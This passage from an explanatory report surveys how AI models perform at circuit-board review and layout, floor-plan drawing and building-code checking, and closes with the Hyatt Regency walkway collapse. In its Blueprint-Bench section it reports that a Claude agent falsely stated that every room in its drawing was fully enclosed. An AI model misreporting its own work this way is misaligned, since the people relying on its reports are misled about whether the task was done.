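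The clearest measured error rates come from code that describes the inside of a chip. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 correct modules and 114 faulty ones, one at a time, and asked whether each met its specification. Eleven models missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty modules, but they differed greatly in how often they rejected correct ones. The last column applies those rejection rates to a design with 98 correct blocks.

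| Model | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected | False alarms in 98 correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 58 |

If the design also has two faulty blocks, all four models will probably find both. The engineer then has about four findings to check with Claude Haiku 5.5 and about 60 with GPT-4.1. Some false alarms came from requirements the model had invented. The rates could be quite different on schematics, because a reviewer also has to find and read datasheets.

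Mahmud found that taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not improve accuracy, because the model usually made the same mistake every time. DRCY's repeated reviews may therefore help less than expected, although its final model re-examines disagreements instead of just counting votes. Mahmud also found that models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs, so companies' demonstrations on planted faults may overstate how well their reviewers do on ordinary work.

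One study, *An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (2026), has measured misses on real board netlists, but only for the narrow task of checking whether a diagnostic circuit monitors each signal. A language model identifies what each pin does, and fixed code searches the circuit graph. The system counts a signal as monitored only if the code finds a path from it to the monitor. Of the 421 signals, 52 had no monitoring, and the system flagged all 52 for review. With so few unmonitored signals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent.

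## Circuit boards: three devices designed by Claude

In 2026, Claude designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry, according to Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026). A little over a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a circuit board. Layout turns a schematic into copper connections, and a bad layout can make a board fail even if it matches a correct schematic.

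### From a schematic to copper

The sensor's power supply in the previous section has a regulator, two resistors and the sensor. To make a board from it, a designer starts with placement, choosing where each part sits and which way it faces. Next comes routing, where the designer draws copper tracks that join all the pads (metal contacts) of each net while keeping different nets apart. Two tracks on the same layer can't cross, so a track that has to get past another changes layers through a via, a small plated hole. Every track takes space that later tracks might need.

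Suppose the board also carries a small radio that sends out the sensor's readings. The radio chip needs a capacitor to supply sudden bursts of current. The schematic shows only that the capacitor joins the 3.3 V net to ground. On the board its distance from the chip matters too, because a track resists sudden changes in current:

voltage dip = inductance of the track × change in current ÷ time taken

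A thin track has an inductance of very roughly 1 nanohenry per millimetre. If the chip's current jumps by 50 milliamps in a nanosecond, a capacitor 20 mm away lets the supply dip by about 1 V, which could make the radio reset. At 2 mm the dip is 0.1 V.

The layout also affects how hot the regulator gets. In dropping 5 V to 3.3 V, the regulator gives off 0.51 watts of heat when the radio draws 300 milliamps. If it warms by 150 °C per watt on its pads alone, it runs 77 °C above room temperature. If a wide area of copper reduces that to 60 °C per watt, it runs 31 °C above. If the sensor measures temperature, it has to sit well away from the regulator.

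The table shows five layouts of the same circuit. USB sends each signal as opposite voltages on two tracks, called a differential pair, and the receiver compares the voltages.

| Layout | Effect | Design rule check |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor 20 mm from the radio | Radio may reset | Passes |
| Regulator on a small patch of copper | Runs hot, may shut down | Passes |
| Regulator's feedback track beside a fast clock signal | Output voltage wobbles | Passes |
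| One track of a fast USB pair 10 mm longer than the other | Voltages arrive a third of a bit apart | Passes, unless the designer set a length limit |
| Two tracks closer together than the factory allows | Possible short circuit | Reports a violation |

In the third row, the regulator holds its output at three times the feedback voltage, so 10 millivolts of interference on the feedback track can move the output by 30 millivolts. In the fourth row, signals travel about 150 mm per nanosecond, and at 5 gigabits per second a bit lasts 0.2 nanoseconds. Even a via affects a fast signal. According to the trade magazine Printed Circuit Design & Fab/Circuits Assembly (2026), every element of a via's geometry sets its inductance, resistance or capacitance.

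### Schematics only, in December 2025

Diode Computers, a Brooklyn company that designs and manufactures boards, describes circuits in its own programming language, Zener, and its software turns the code into a KiCad project. In 2025 it helped Anthropic train Claude on an early step in board design. Claude received a chip's documentation and had to write a reference design, which is a schematic of the chip with all the supporting parts it needs. The documentation often doesn't specify exact parts, so the test checked requirements such as "at least 22uF of capacitance between power and ground".

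Diode's engineers then compared pairs of designs without knowing which model had made each one. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (2025) reports that they preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's designs to Opus 4's in 60 per cent of comparisons and to Sonnet 4's in 82 per cent. The article's summary, that the engineers preferred Sonnet 4.5 eight times out of ten, is accurate only for the comparison with Sonnet 4. These preferences don't show that the designs work, because an engineer can prefer the better of two faulty schematics and the comparison did not involve building anything.

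By Diode's own account of its workflow, people and other software still did much of the work. According to Ur Rehman, Claude drafted about 250 reference designs in two weeks, and Diode's engineers reviewed them. Circuit simulations gave Claude measured values, such as a filter's gain, so it could correct designs that missed their specifications. For new boards, Claude could search a library of circuit blocks whose layouts Diode had already used in real products. It also suggested positions for capacitors near the pins they serve. Engineers concentrated on routing and signal quality, and signed off every design.

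### The three devices

By November 2026 the same partnership had moved from schematics to whole devices. Claude Fable 5.2 took a short request and produced the technical specification, schematic, board layout, parts list and firmware (the software that runs on a device's chips). EconoTimes reports that Diode assembled the devices under the model's direction, so people still did the physical work.

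Claude also revised its layouts as it worked. On the speakerphone, it moved some signals to different pins of a chip, which made the copper less crowded and freed space on the board. Many chips let the designer choose among several pins for a signal. If a microcontroller's clock and data pins are in the opposite order from a sensor's, the two tracks have to cross, and swapping the two signals on the microcontroller removes the crossing.

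After the swap, the schematic has to show the new pins and the firmware has to use them. If the firmware still sends the clock to the old pin, the sensor does not respond, even though the board passes both its rule checks. A conventional autorouter, which draws tracks automatically, treats the netlist as fixed and would look for a way around the crossing. A model that writes the schematic, layout and firmware can change all three, as long as it keeps them consistent.

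On the hub, Claude redrew paths where connections crossed. Its designs also routed and spaced the USB and Ethernet conductors to preserve signal timing, which a check of the connections alone would not require.

EconoTimes also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69 per cent on PCB Gym, an internal test of placement and routing, while the earlier Fable 5 scored 25 per cent. The gain makes luck a less likely explanation for the three devices, but outsiders can't inspect the test, so it is weaker evidence than a physical board that can be tested.

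Three working devices are weak evidence of how often Claude's designs work. If half of its designs worked, three in a row would still succeed one time in eight. Anthropic sells the model and Diode sells boards designed with it, so both gain from a good result. The claim also covers only the circuitry, so the devices could still have badly fitting cases or firmware bugs.

### A synthesizer built by a customer

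A project by someone with no stake in the result shows some of the problems outside the circuitry. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) asked the model to design a module for a modular synthesizer, a rack of separate units that musicians wire together. The module had to play several notes at once, take MIDI input (the standard signal from electronic keyboards), show its waveform on a display and fit in a panel about 60 mm wide.

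Claude worked for about thirty minutes, including writing the software and drawing pictures of the result. Svensson had needed several evenings for simpler boards. He ordered the components from four suppliers and measured them when they arrived, because their documentation left out details that affected the board. The measurements led to a small revision before he sent the files to a factory. He soldered the parts following Claude's instructions and loaded the software, and the module worked.

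The revision came from Svensson's measurements, which neither a simulation nor a rule check could have replaced. If a knob's mounting pins are 0.5 mm away from the position given in its datasheet, the design files will all match but the part won't fit. The finished module's knobs are also so close together that Svensson calls its ergonomics terrible, although he plans to set them once and leave them.

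As he points out, the circuit is not very advanced. A ready-made processor board performs most of the device's functions, and Claude's circuitry supplies it with power and control signals. The project cost about $200, partly because the factory's minimum order was five boards.

### How often agents finish the routing

Larger tests give success rates, but only for routing. *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026) connects AI models to KiCad's own routing commands and tests them on 679 real open-source boards, with the tracks removed and the components left in place. After each command, the model sees the exact state of the board and any rule violations. A board counts as a clean pass only if every connection is complete and KiCad reports no violations, because a single violation can stop a factory from making the board.

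With this feedback, GPT-5.4 passed 65 per cent of 99 small boards, counting the best of five attempts at each. It passed only 19 per cent when it had to plan all its commands in advance, and 2 per cent when it wrote the board file directly. On ten medium boards, with 31 to 100 pads each, it passed none even with feedback. Freerouting, a conventional autorouter, passed 78 per cent of the medium boards and took about ten seconds per board, while GPT-5.4 took more than fourteen minutes.

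In November, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PCBRouteAgent*, did much better on the same boards by giving the language model less to do. (They are a different team from the one behind BenchCAD.) Their system works in four steps:

1. Fixed code finds a short set of links that joins each net's pads, and puts the nets with the shortest total length first.
2. It marks a corridor on the board for each link, and a region for a via where the track has to change layers.
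3. KiCad's router draws the tracks. If something is in the way, it tries to go around the obstacle, push other tracks aside or start from a different pad.
4. When all of that fails, the language model receives a report of what blocked the track. It then changes the order, the corridor or the via region, and the tracks outside that change stay where they are.

The table gives the percentage of boards with a clean pass. Each figure reflects one attempt per board, except that the researchers repeated some runs on medium boards when the model returned no usable response.

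| System | 99 small boards | 10 medium boards | 10 large boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in PCBWorld | 42 | 0 | – |
| Freerouting | 75 | 64 | 30 |
| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 93 | 80 | 10 |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 100 | 40 |
| The original designers' tracks | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The model's revisions took the medium boards from no passes to ten out of ten, whereas in MillBill, the machining system, the fixed software did nearly as well without its language model. Without the revisions, the fixed code completed 89 per cent of the connections on the medium boards, but the last few usually need a change to the plan, such as moving an earlier track. The sample is small, and a system that passed only three quarters of such boards in the long run would still get ten out of ten about one time in 18.

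On the ten large boards, which have more than 100 pads each, the system with Opus 5.5 completed 95 per cent of the connections on average, but six boards failed. The original tracks also failed on one of them, so nine passes may be the practical maximum in this test.

Calling the model only when the router gets stuck also costs less. With Haiku 5.5, PCBRouteAgent made 172 model calls over all 247 boards, including 128 artificial ones, and cost $4.77. When Haiku routed the same boards command by command in PCBWorld, it made 22,529 calls and cost $20.72.

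These pass rates don't measure placement, which the designers had already done, and the medium and large boards all had only two copper layers. A clean pass also mostly reflects geometry. Zhang and colleagues found boards where every connection was complete but the agent had overlooked differential pairs. The USB tracks in the earlier table could fail in the same way without lowering the score.

*PCB-Bench* tests models with questions on circuit board layout, including about 3,700 text items written or checked by experts. It found large gaps in models' ability to reason about positions, follow design constraints and interpret engineers' files. Answering questions about a layout is a different skill from producing one, and Song and colleagues note that the benchmark does not test whether a model can route a board.

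### GPT-6 Astra's demonstration in KiCad

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model could lay out a circuit board in KiCad, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A video showed the model placing components and routing the copper from a supplied schematic. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) reports that the run took 2 minutes 54 seconds, which OpenAI condensed to 15 seconds in the video.

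The demonstration goes further than PCBWorld in one respect, because Astra also placed the parts. But it is a single run, so it gives no success rate. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB", meaning a factory could make it. Whether the circuit would work depends on things the video did not measure, such as the dips, heat and interference described above. Quilter, which sells a competing layout system, says OpenAI's launch post included no benchmark for circuit boards.

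In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, an article for the hardware site Hackaday, Posch (2026) presented the video alongside a score from EEBench, a test of AI agents on electrical engineering. Astra scored 69.3 per cent (±10), about the same as Claude Opus 5, but was faster and cost less. The developers of atopile run the test. Their product lets people and AI agents design KiCad boards by writing code, so they benefit if models do better with code than with a mouse.

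The EEBench score can't confirm the video, because the benchmark's 13 tasks test circuit design through simulation and do not include layout. Technical performance counts for 65 per cent of the score, and cost relative to the price of a reference parts list counts for 35 per cent. If this is a plain weighted average, 69.3 could mean full marks for cost and 53 per cent for technical performance, or full marks for technical performance and 12 per cent for cost. An engineer would need the separate technical score to decide whether to trust the circuit.

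### Quilter's objections

Quilter published its critique of the Astra video four days after the launch, and says readers should weigh Quilter's own evidence as they would any vendor's. The critique's central argument is that engineers learned to distrust autorouters because a fully connected board can still work badly. The neglected differential pairs in PCBRouteAgent support this argument, and that paper comes from researchers with no layout product to defend.

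A second argument is that language models reason poorly about geometry. Quilter cites a test in which all 19 models scored below 50 per cent on the hardest level. GPT-5.4 scored 2 per cent when it wrote the board file directly, which is consistent with this. But two months after Quilter's article, revisions by a language model working from pictures and coordinates raised the number of successful medium boards from none to all ten. KiCad's router still drew the copper, which is close to Quilter's suggestion that such a model could direct more specialised tools.

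Quilter also argues that placement and routing are one problem, because a designer can't judge a placement without trying to route it. It says a model working through KiCad places the parts first and then routes the board. That may describe the Astra run, but it doesn't fit the speakerphone, where Claude went back and changed the pins when the copper became crowded.

Quilter's strongest remaining objection is that a language model has to call a separate program to check a board's physics and then interpret the result correctly. Quilter's own system checks features such as the spacing of differential pairs while it generates a layout. None of the public scores above measures how well models run and interpret these checks. Quilter says that users of AI models with KiCad describe them as moderately good on ordinary boards and very bad with high-frequency signals. Those are forum comments from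 before Fable 5.2, whose working USB and Ethernet designs suggest some progress.

Quilter's evidence for its own product is similar in form to Anthropic's. Quilter's system laid out an eight-layer computer motherboard that runs Linux, and the board needed no second version. The company has published the design files, so outsiders can at least inspect the layout.

### From a prototype to a production board

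A prototype shows that one copy of a design works on a particular day, usually at room temperature and with a good power supply. Manufacturers need much more than that before they make thousands of copies. Posch points out that several independent engineers normally review a production board, which must handle edge cases and pass strict tests.

The sensor's regulator shows how an edge case can hide. If the two resistors may each be off by 5 per cent and the regulator's 1.1 V reference by 2 per cent, the worst combination is R1 at 21 kΩ, R2 at 9.5 kΩ and a reference of 1.122 V:

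1.122 V × (1 + 21 ÷ 9.5) = 3.60 V

That is the most the sensor can take, before allowing for any interference. Three prototypes would almost certainly land closer to 3.3 V and work, but in a long production run, a few boards could come close enough to the limit to damage the sensor. Resistors accurate to 1 per cent fix the problem cheaply by bringing the worst case down to 3.41 V, but the designer would find the problem only by calculating the worst case in advance or testing many boards.

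Repeated builds also expose faults that may not appear in a small sample. If a weak solder joint affects 2 per cent of boards, there is a 94 per cent chance that three prototypes will all work, while a run of 1,000 will contain about 20 bad boards. Svensson can repair a bad joint himself, but a company with speakerphones in a thousand offices has to pay for returns.

A product also has to pass certification. The United States and the European Union limit how much radio interference electronic devices may emit, and a USB or Ethernet cable can act as an antenna for noise from the board. The usual remedies for excess interference include moving tracks, adding filters or changing the ground layer, so a device that needed no circuit fixes on the bench may still need them to pass. According to EconoTimes, the three builds do not show whether the devices would meet certification standards or stay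 reliable over long use.

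## Floor plans: Blueprint-Bench and building layouts

Houses usually aren't prototyped, so mistakes in a floor plan have to be found on paper. AI models have become much better at working out how the rooms of a home connect. In 2025 most of them did no better than guessing, but by the autumn of 2026 the best one matched a human's score on the main test. That test doesn't cover exits, though, and models have been poor at spotting doors on real architectural drawings.

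### A flat with four rooms

An example flat is 10 m wide and 6 m deep, ignoring wall thickness. The hall runs from the front door to the back wall, with the living room on one side and the bathroom and bedroom on the other.

| Room | Size | Area | Doors to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 4.5 × 6 m | 27 m² | Hall |
| Bedroom | 4 × 4 m | 16 m² | Hall, bathroom |
| Hall | 1.5 × 6 m | 9 m² | Outside, living room, bedroom, bathroom |
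| Bathroom | 4 × 2 m | 8 m² | Hall, bedroom |

The last column is a graph, like a netlist, with rooms as points and doors as links. The other columns depend on the scale. At 1:50, the bedroom is an 80 mm square on paper. A reader who mistakes the scale for 1:100 gets a bedroom 8 m square, four times the true area.

Now suppose the drafter leaves out the door between the hall and the bedroom. The only way out of the bedroom is then through the bathroom, and if a guest has locked both bathroom doors, the person in the bedroom can leave only by a window. The International Building Code, the model for most American building codes, doesn't allow the way out of a sleeping area to lead through a bathroom. The plan still looks normal, because every room has a door and the right area, and a person can walk from any room to the front door. Measuring the route doesn't reveal the problem either. With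 the doors in ordinary positions, the walk from the far corner of the bedroom to the front door is about 8.1 m through the hall door and 8.5 m through the bathroom.

### How Blueprint-Bench compares two plans

*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models can draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs of its interior. The researchers, who work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, used 50 apartments and adapted the correct plans from the official ones in the property listings. Language models write the plan as SVG, a text format for line drawings, and image generators draw it directly.

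Every plan has to follow nine drawing rules so that a fixed program can read it. Walls are black lines, doors are green lines on top of them, and each room has one red dot in the middle. The model must leave out windows, furniture and exits. The program then works as follows:

1. It finds the red dots and counts each one as a room.
2. From each dot it spreads outwards until it meets black or green, and the area it fills is the room. If a wall has a gap, the fill leaks into the next room.
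3. It numbers the rooms by size, with 1 for the largest.
4. It searches the walls for green and records which two rooms each door joins.
5. It compares the connections with those in the correct plan, dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one.

The last calculation, called Jaccard similarity, is the same as IoU except that it counts doors instead of volume. It makes up half of the score. Another 20 per cent depends on how many doors each room has, 10 per cent on the number of rooms, 10 per cent on how densely the rooms are connected, 5 per cent on the number of doors and 5 per cent on whether the doors are in horizontal or vertical walls.

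In the four-room flat, the living room is 1, the bedroom 2, the hall 3 and the bathroom 4. The front door doesn't count, so the correct connections are 1–3, 2–3, 3–4 and 2–4.

| Plan that the model draws | Connections matched | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Correct, but with no way out of the flat | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Every room twice as long and twice as wide | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
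| No door between hall and bedroom | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| All doors correct, but the hall slightly smaller than the bathroom | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, drawing the hall a little too small swaps the numbers of the hall and the bathroom, so the door from the living room to the hall becomes 1–4 instead of 1–3 and no longer matches. A harmless error in size is therefore penalized more than a missing door on the escape route.

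Petersson and colleagues know about this weakness. They first tried having language models read the plans, which would have let them label rooms by type. The models repeatedly described adjacent rooms as connected when there was no door between them, and often named the living room as the largest room when it wasn't. The researchers also tried comparing the shapes of the walls, but small mistakes then had large and unpredictable effects on the score.

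### From guessing to the human baseline

The researchers set two baselines. The lower one came from AI models that drew typical floor plans without seeing any photographs. The upper one came from a person who drew plans of 12 apartments from photographs, following the same rules. This person connected the rooms correctly in every plan and lost points only on ranking the rooms by size. Petersson and colleagues suspect that a different scoring method would have put the human much further ahead.

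In September 2025, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 did better than the plans drawn without photographs, but most systems did not. Google's image generator Nano Banana kept adding furniture and windows. GPT Image mostly followed the rules but still scored about the same as the lower baseline.

Agents that could look at the photographs repeatedly and revise their drawings did little better. Codex with GPT-5 viewed all the images, wrote a script to draw the plan and submitted it without looking at the result. Claude Code with Claude 4 Opus checked its drawing, found mistakes and redrew the plan several times, but its final statement that every room was fully enclosed was false.

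Version 2 appeared in May 2026 and tests only agents. Each agent works through the 50 apartments in order and keeps a notepad, so it can use what it learned from one apartment on the next. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* rescales the scores so that the lower baseline becomes 0 and a perfect plan 1. If plans drawn without photographs averaged 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.7 would become 0.5. This removes the credit a model could earn just by knowing what apartments are usually like. Scores from the first version don't have this adjustment, so they can't be compared directly with scores from the second.

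| Agent | Score in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| Human, on 12 of the apartments | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.067 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 was one of the three best models when the new version of the benchmark came out, but five months later it was eleventh. Claude Haiku 4.5, released by Anthropic in October 2025, did no better than the lower baseline. The best score has risen by about 0.04 a month. *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a short description of the test by the research group Epoch AI, points out that the scoring involves no AI judge, so the gains can't come from a judge becoming more lenient. In May, all the models already scored about 90 per cent on the number of rooms, and the top models did better because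 they identified more accurately which rooms connected.

The tie with the human is weaker evidence than the rise in scores. The human's score covers only 12 apartments, which may have been easier or harder than the other 38. If the human again lost marks mainly for ranking rooms by size, a model could match the human's total with some doors in the wrong places. Since the plans contain no exits, a model could score 1 without being able to tell whether people could get out of the building.

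### Counting doors on real plans

Most people in the building industry start from drawings rather than the photographs used in Blueprint-Bench. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models images of 120 real floor plans and asked how many doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets each plan showed. The table gives the percentage of plans on which three of the strongest models got the number exactly right.

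| Object | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| Toilets | 82 | 76 | 76 |
| Doors | 39 | 28 | 16 |
| Windows | 34 | 27 | 16 |

None of the other seven models got above 12 per cent on doors or 18 per cent on windows. The paper's abstract gives a range of 40 to 55 per cent for doors and windows, which better fits the averages over all four objects. Bedrooms and toilets usually have a printed label, so a model can count them by reading. A door is normally just an arc and a gap in a wall, and a window is a break filled with thin lines. Drafters also draw both differently. The models misread door swings, took other openings for windows and overlooked items in crowded parts of the plan.

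Exact counts are a strict measure. If a model treated each door correctly nine times out of ten and its errors never cancelled out, it would get the total right on only 35 per cent of plans with ten doors. Gemini's door counts were off by 15 per cent on average, so it probably detected most of them. Some of the wrong totals may also come from misapplying the complicated counting rules rather than misreading the plans. A double door counted as two doors, a glazed French door counted as a window, and several windows without a gap between them counted as one.

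The same study tested models with 192 questions about 21 drawings. The top models answered 70 to 95 per cent of the text-reading questions correctly, and 60 to nearly 80 per cent of those about spatial relationships. Counting was again the weakest skill. On mechanical drawings, models show a similar gap between reading text and relating parts of a sheet. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the progress on Blueprint-Bench suggests that current ones would do better. Li and colleagues mention two newer tests in the same field, ArchPlanVQA for floor plans and DrawingVQA for construction drawings.

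Kondratenko and colleagues conclude that models can already help people search drawings and find likely inconsistencies, but that nobody should rely on them alone to verify fire exits or travel distances. Their test used only pictures, whereas many architects now work with building information models (BIM), files that store every door as an object with a width and a position. A few lines of code can count the doors in such a file without error.

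### Drawing a plan from a brief

A client might ask for the four-room flat in a sentence or two: a living room of about 27 m², a bedroom of 16 m² with its own door to the bathroom, and a hall that connects everything. *HouseMind*, the system that *Tokenization Allows Multimodal Large Language Models to Understand, Generate and Edit Architectural Floor Plans* (2026) presents, learns to turn such text into a layout:

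1. The researchers convert each existing plan into a structured record of its rooms, with the type, area and centre of each room and the spatial relation between every pair.
2. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, writes two descriptions from the record. One summarises the layout, and the other includes the areas, positions and relations.
3. The system represents the plan itself as tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes, so that the model can handle rooms in the same way as words.
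4. It trains on 76,122 examples that mix the short and detailed descriptions. The researchers keep another 2,308 for testing.
5. Given a new description, the trained model produces the tokens for a plan. It can also describe a plan or edit one, for example by adding or removing a room.

The training descriptions all come from existing plans, so their requirements can always be met together. A client's requirements may conflict, for example if the requested rooms add up to 70 m² in a 60 m² flat. An architect would raise the problem with the client, but a model trained only on consistent descriptions has seen no examples of requests it should refuse. Spatial relations also don't fully specify how rooms connect, because two rooms can be side by side without a door between them. In the faulty version of the flat, the bedroom is still beside the hall and every area is exactly as requested.

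A brief like this one contains six requirements that a program could check: two areas and four connections. A method that met each requirement 95 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all six in about three plans out of four. An average over single requirements therefore makes a generator look more dependable than it is for a client who needs all of them met.

Professional architects usually start with a sketch. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, gave 13 models his rough sketches for a simple house and the finished drawings of a different house as a style example. From these, the models produced a full set of construction drawings directly, without CAD software. Gallagher, an architect, found that no model released before September 2026 drew the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout. Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, did best. It was the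 only model to draw the roof correctly, with its two different slopes, although its first draft had errors along the roof's edges.

Gallagher then corrected Opus 5.5's drawings as he would a junior colleague's, with written comments and two rounds of marks in red. He judges the final set good enough for a building permit. This is one architect's opinion of drawings for one house. Opus 5.5 also got the most help because its first draft was the best, so the final drawings exaggerate its lead over the others. The first drafts are the fairer comparison, and they are consistent with Blueprint-Bench, where Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and its predecessor 0.304.

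### Checking a plan against building rules

Software can check many building rules without any AI if the plan is a structured file. It reads door widths and room areas directly, and it finds the longest escape route by calculating the shortest path to an exit from every point. To check the bathroom rule, it removes the bathroom from the graph and tests whether the bedroom still connects to the outside. The bedroom still connects through the hall in the correct flat, but not in the flat with the missing door.

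Even rules that look purely numerical need decisions, however. The rules in the table are from the International Building Code.

| Rule | What a program computes | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The front door needs a clear opening of 32 inches (81 cm) | The width | Whether the number on the plan is the opening or the door itself, which is about 5 cm wider |
| In an office without sprinklers, the walk to an exit may be at most 200 feet (61 m) | The shortest path | Where the furniture will stand |
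| The way out of a bedroom may not lead through a bathroom | The route | Whether the room marked "study" is really a bedroom |
| People must be able to open an exit door without "special knowledge or effort" | Nothing, from the plan alone | Whether an unusual lock or latch is acceptable |

Furniture can reverse the result of a check because the code measures the distance to an exit along the "natural and unobstructed path". Suppose the farthest desk in an office is 40 m along the building and 30 m across it from the nearest exit. In the empty room, the path is a straight line of 50 m, which passes. If rows of desks force people to walk along the aisles, the path is 70 m, which fails.

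AI models can now place those desks as well. In OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5*, a worked example for developers, the model receives a picture of an empty floor plan, a written planning policy and a catalogue of furniture dimensions. It infers the walls, doors and stairs from the picture and proposes a layout. Anyone using a model this way should rerun the distance check on the furnished plan.

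Language models can also translate the rules into formulas for a program. Kondratenko and colleagues cite research in which models managed this, but not reliably enough to make decisions on their own. A slightly wrong translation is hard to notice. If a model turns the bathroom rule into "every bedroom must have a route to an exit", the formula is sensible and the program runs, but the flat with the missing door passes.

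When a plan exists only as a scan, the check also depends on a model finding the doors correctly. If the model overlooks the door between the hall and the bedroom, the program reports a false violation, which an architect can dismiss by looking at the sheet. If the door is missing but the model assumes one because the two rooms share a wall, as the language models did in Petersson and colleagues' trial, the program wrongly approves the plan.

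## The Hyatt Regency walkways: how a drawing error passes review

Experienced people approve faulty drawings too. On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowd, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator's drawings had changed how the walkways hung from the roof, which doubled the load on the connections supporting the upper walkway. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped those drawings as reviewed.

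### One rod becomes two

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and a third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. Each walkway rested on three hollow steel cross beams, with a vertical steel rod through each end of every beam. A nut and washer on each rod supported the beam from below.

On the original drawings, each rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam and down to the second-floor beam. These rods were awkward to make because the screw thread had to reach up to the nut under the fourth-floor beam. The fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and another, 102 mm further in, from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam.

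The US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, investigated the collapse. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues calculated the loads in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). Loads here are in kilonewtons (kN), and one kilonewton is about the weight of 100 kg.

1. One span, the stretch of walkway between two beams, weighs about 73 kN according to the drawings.
2. The design also has to allow for a dense crowd, at 4.79 kN per square metre. That adds 107 kN, for a total of about 180 kN per span.
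3. Each beam supports half of the span on either side of it, which adds up to one whole span. Its two rods share that load, so each walkway puts about 90 kN on each rod.
4. With one long rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam carries only the fourth-floor walkway, or 90 kN. The second-floor walkway hangs from the rod lower down and puts no load on the fourth-floor beam.
5. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam. The nut under that beam now carries both walkways, or about 180 kN.

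Two people hanging from the same rope each support their own weight. If the lower one lets go of the rope and grabs the upper one's ankles, the rope still carries the same load, but the upper one's hands carry twice as much.

| Fourth-floor connection | One rod, as first drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the building code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
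| Estimated real strength | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Real strength as a share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The second row is the design load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.67.

At most 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell. The most heavily loaded connection carried about 95 kN, of which 84 kN was the walkways' own weight. Marshall and colleagues estimated its strength at about 81 kN, based on tests of copies. Since the walkways had stayed up for about a year, the real connection must have been slightly stronger than that, but it had almost no capacity left for people. When one connection gave way, its load moved to others that had no spare capacity either.

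The original rods would have held that evening, because no connection would have carried more than 51 kN, but they would still have fallen well short of the code. The third-floor walkway, whose rods nobody had changed, had only 53 per cent of the expected strength. The earlier review had therefore missed a weak connection before the fabricator made it worse.

### What the reviewers had in front of them

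On the drawing, the change replaced one line with two lines 102 mm apart. The nuts, washers and beams stayed the same. The new lower rods met the code, with a load of 90 kN against a limit of 95 kN. Marshall and colleagues found that the builders had followed the fabricator's drawings and that neither materials nor workmanship played a significant role in the collapse, so an inspector comparing the steel with the drawings would have found little to object to.

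Like this one, the most dangerous drawing errors are often small, plausible where they appear, and wrong only in relation to another part. Other examples are swapping the two resistors beside the sensor's regulator and leaving out the door between the hall and the bedroom in the four-room flat. Leaving the roof off a plan is a bigger mistake but less dangerous, because someone will notice it.

Software that checks one part at a time could miss the Hyatt error as well. A simulation of the fourth-floor walkway alone, loaded with its own weight and crowd, gives 90 kN per connection in both designs. A program that compares the two sets of drawings would list the extra rods but not calculate how they change the load. Someone has to trace the load from the second-floor walkway up to the roof to find the error.

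The review documents that the city gave the investigators were about fire protection, and led to an agreement to enclose the steel in plasterboard. The plasterboard made up about 13 per cent of the weight of a typical span, but the investigators couldn't establish whether the structural drawings allowed for it, and they never obtained the original structural calculations. The stamps don't show what each reviewer checked. The engineers later lost their licences over the design.

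### How small error rates add up

An engineering drawing can contain hundreds of dimensions, tolerances, symbols and notes. Suppose a drawing has 200 such items and the system that drafts it gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, so that one wrong item doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of a drawing with no errors is:

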